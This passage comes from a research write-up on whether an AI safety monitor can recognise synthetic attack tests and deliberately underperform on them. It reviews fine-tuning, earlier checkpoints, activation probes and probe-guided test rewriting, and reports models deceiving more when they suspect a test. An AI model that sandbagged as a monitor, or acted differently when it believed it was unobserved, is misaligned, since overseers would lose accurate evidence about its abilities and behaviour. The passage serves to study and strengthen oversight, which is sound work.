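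Suppose the monitor scores 50% when asked about synthetic attacks, but a copy comes close to its fully trained accuracy after a change to only 5% of its parameters. If comparable models need far more training, the monitor probably had the ability already. This wouldn't show whether the monitor had held back or just had a bad prompt. The method is also untested for this purpose, because Kane and colleagues studied tendencies in models that were already capable of the behaviour, not hidden abilities. It failed on one of their models, which they had trained to leave tasks unfinished and which relearned its hidden behaviour as slowly as the others learned it.

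### Training without real attacks

The shortage of real attacks limits all of this. Overseers can fine-tune the copy on real and simulated harmless sessions, but they need to know how well it recognises synthetic attacks.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on one task carries over to another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked performance on the rest, and sometimes on tasks locked with a different password. Taylor and colleagues found that training on benchmarks where a model was already doing its best did not restore its performance on the ones where it wasn't.

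The two results are compatible, because the problems in the 2024 training data were locked. They suggest that training on harmless sessions would help if the monitor had been holding back on those sessions too. If it held back only on attacks, the training might not change that, in which case overseers would see an excellent score on harmless sessions and a misleading 50% on attacks. Even a few real attacks would be valuable, since a single example worked in the auditing game, though the tasks there had much longer answers than a verdict.

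Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform behind a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. Their sample was small, with ten models across a trial game and the main one. A fine-tuned copy's score is therefore a much better lower bound on the monitor's ability than the monitor's own answer, but the true ability may be higher.

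### Relatives and earlier checkpoints

Overseers might instead ask a model that is similar to the monitor but that they have less reason to distrust, such as its predecessor or a checkpoint (a saved copy) from earlier in its training.

Older models tend to be worse at telling tests from real sessions. Li and colleagues tested three companies' closed models on the same collection of both, and in each family the newest model had the highest AUC. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.31 between tests and real sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, which raises that minimum to 0.49. Overseers who relied on the older model could have believed that a 90% catch rate in tests might guarantee a catch rate of up to 59% in use, but the newer model's score caps the guarantee at 41%.

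An earlier checkpoint is more similar to the monitor. It has the same architecture and was trained on much of the same text, so it has probably memorised many of the same details. Heidari and colleagues examined four stages in the training of two Olmo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are useful for this purpose because their developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. The base models, trained only to predict text, already separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats in their activations. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, made the separation clearer.

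After that, the direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of prompt barely changed. Heidari and colleagues compared this direction across stages, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction. Every pair of later stages scored at least 0.998, while the base models scored 0.72 and 0.83 against the later stages. Stated awareness kept growing in the larger model, where the share of answers with any hint of it rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% at the end.

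This suggests that a checkpoint from just after supervised fine-tuning could have most of the finished model's ability to recognise tests. But the comparison used benchmark questions and chats, and long agent transcripts may require skills that appear later in training. The checkpoint also lacks anything the monitor learned afterwards, including from any synthetic attacks in the monitor's later training data. And nobody knows when in training a model acquires goals of its own, so an early checkpoint is easier to trust but might still be dishonest.

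Comparing checkpoints may be more informative than testing any one of them. Overseers could fine-tune each checkpoint on the same labelled transcripts and plot its accuracy. If accuracy rose steadily and then dropped at the final checkpoint, while the model kept improving at other tasks, they would have good reason to suspect the final model was deliberately underperforming.

### Reading the monitor's activations

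Overseers with access to the monitor's weights can also look inside it for signs of recognition, without questioning it. The usual tool is a linear probe, which measures how far the model's activations lie along a direction that represents a concept such as "this is a test".

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote or collected six sets of contrasting texts, such as answers that said yes or no to being in an evaluation. They derived a direction from each set at each of the model's 80 layers, using the same averaging method as Chaudhary and colleagues, which gave 480 probes. On excerpts from testing and deployment, the best probe from each set had an AUC between 0.642 and 0.829. They chose the probe that worked best across other datasets, which had an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length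 alone gave 0.584 and a random direction gave 0.517.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied this probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified 37% of the prompts in one set as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They take this as a sign that such prompts already look artificial to the model.

The probe probably doesn't measure recognition itself. In another experiment, the researchers instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge. Pushing its activations along the directions they had found recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The model's belief about its situation clearly affected its accuracy, but pushing along these directions did little to change that belief.

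*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a likely reason for such problems. Researchers often train probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova varied layout and purpose separately in prompts to a smaller Llama model. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both layouts in both classes |
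|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual language | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second kind of training mostly fixed the problem, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks because all the casual tests came from one collection of dialogues, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

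### Rewriting until the probe is satisfied

If a probe can recognise tests, overseers could use it to choose more realistic versions of them. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried this with the probe Nguyen and colleagues had selected. They started from 371 role-play scenarios that invite a model to deceive someone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five more natural versions of each, and the researchers kept the version the probe scored as most like real use. Six models then answered each original and its rewrite, and another model classified each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

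The average probe score rose by 30%, from 0.056 to 0.073, but the share of prompts that passed the 0.103 threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to only 26.4%. The models' answers changed much more. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The fall in deception ranged from 3 points for the smallest model to 39 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the probe was built on.

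Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deceive when they think they are in a test. But the rewrites often changed the task. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed in character and invented technical problems. In the rewrite, the employee asks the model what to tell the manager, and the answer counted as honest. A model may lie when it plays a liar and still advise a real person to tell the truth, whether or not it suspects a test. The rewriting instructions called for this change from role-play to advice, so it probably affected many of the 371 items.

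Even a rewrite that preserved the task might score well on the probe without removing the model's awareness that it is being tested. A probe reads one direction among thousands, and the model may use information along others. Suppose that in the probe's training data, tests have both a tidy layout and inconsistent details, while real sessions have neither. Layout alone separates the two, so the probe may learn only layout. If the developer's request in the invoice transcript is a neat numbered list, turning it into a hurried paragraph can produce a high score, but the mismatched file lengths remain and the monitor can still detect them.

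Choosing the highest-scoring version also favours the probe's errors. If half the variation in scores among the rewrites reflects realism and half is error, about half of the apparent gain from picking the winner will be error. More rounds of rewriting would make this worse, as happened to the generators trained against a frozen discriminator. The probe also becomes less useful as a warning, because overseers have kept only the transcripts it scored highest. They could check the result with a new probe, but one trained on the same contrast would probably have learned the same shortcut.

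### Testing the probes on a known case

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark suspected tests with a section sign. It is a model organism, meaning a model with a known trait that researchers can use to check their methods. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 documents about a fictional family of models that behave this way, then trained it further on edited answers that kept the sign but contained no reasoning about tests.

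The sign seemed to follow the model's beliefs. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and in 14.8% of real conversations from WildChat. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% when the prompt also said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset.

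None of the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict the sign from earlier activations. They tried ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely, and Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations. Across four datasets, the median AUC was 0.661 for the best linear probe, 0.717 for the best version of the Jacobian Lens, and 0.632 for the best version of the Activation Oracles. All three methods did about as well as chance on one dataset, a set of prompts designed to trigger evaluation awareness. The AUCs may be lower on new data, since each is the best of several versions.

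Some directions influenced the model but predicted little. Pushing the activations along one of them toward "evaluation" raised the rate of signs on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Yet reading that direction just before the model began its reasoning gave an AUC below 0.5 on three of the four datasets. Heidari and colleagues also found a direction that could make models mention testing more often but barely predicted when they would. Overseers therefore can't validate a probe by showing that its direction changes the model's behaviour.

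Probes are more useful for proving that a monitor has detected something than for proving that it hasn't. Overseers could train a probe on the monitor's activations, using their own labelled transcripts of real and synthetic sessions in the same format, and test it on held-out transcripts. If the probe separated the two well, the monitor's activations would contain the information needed to identify the synthetic sessions, even if the monitor's own answers were no better than chance. If the probe failed, that would be evidence only that similar probes would fail, just as a discriminator's failure is evidence only about similar discriminators.

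There isn't yet a known case for testing the methods on agents' transcripts. In two sets of agent tasks, Donnelly and colleagues' model almost never used the sign, even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. They attribute this to the format, which was very different from its training prompts.
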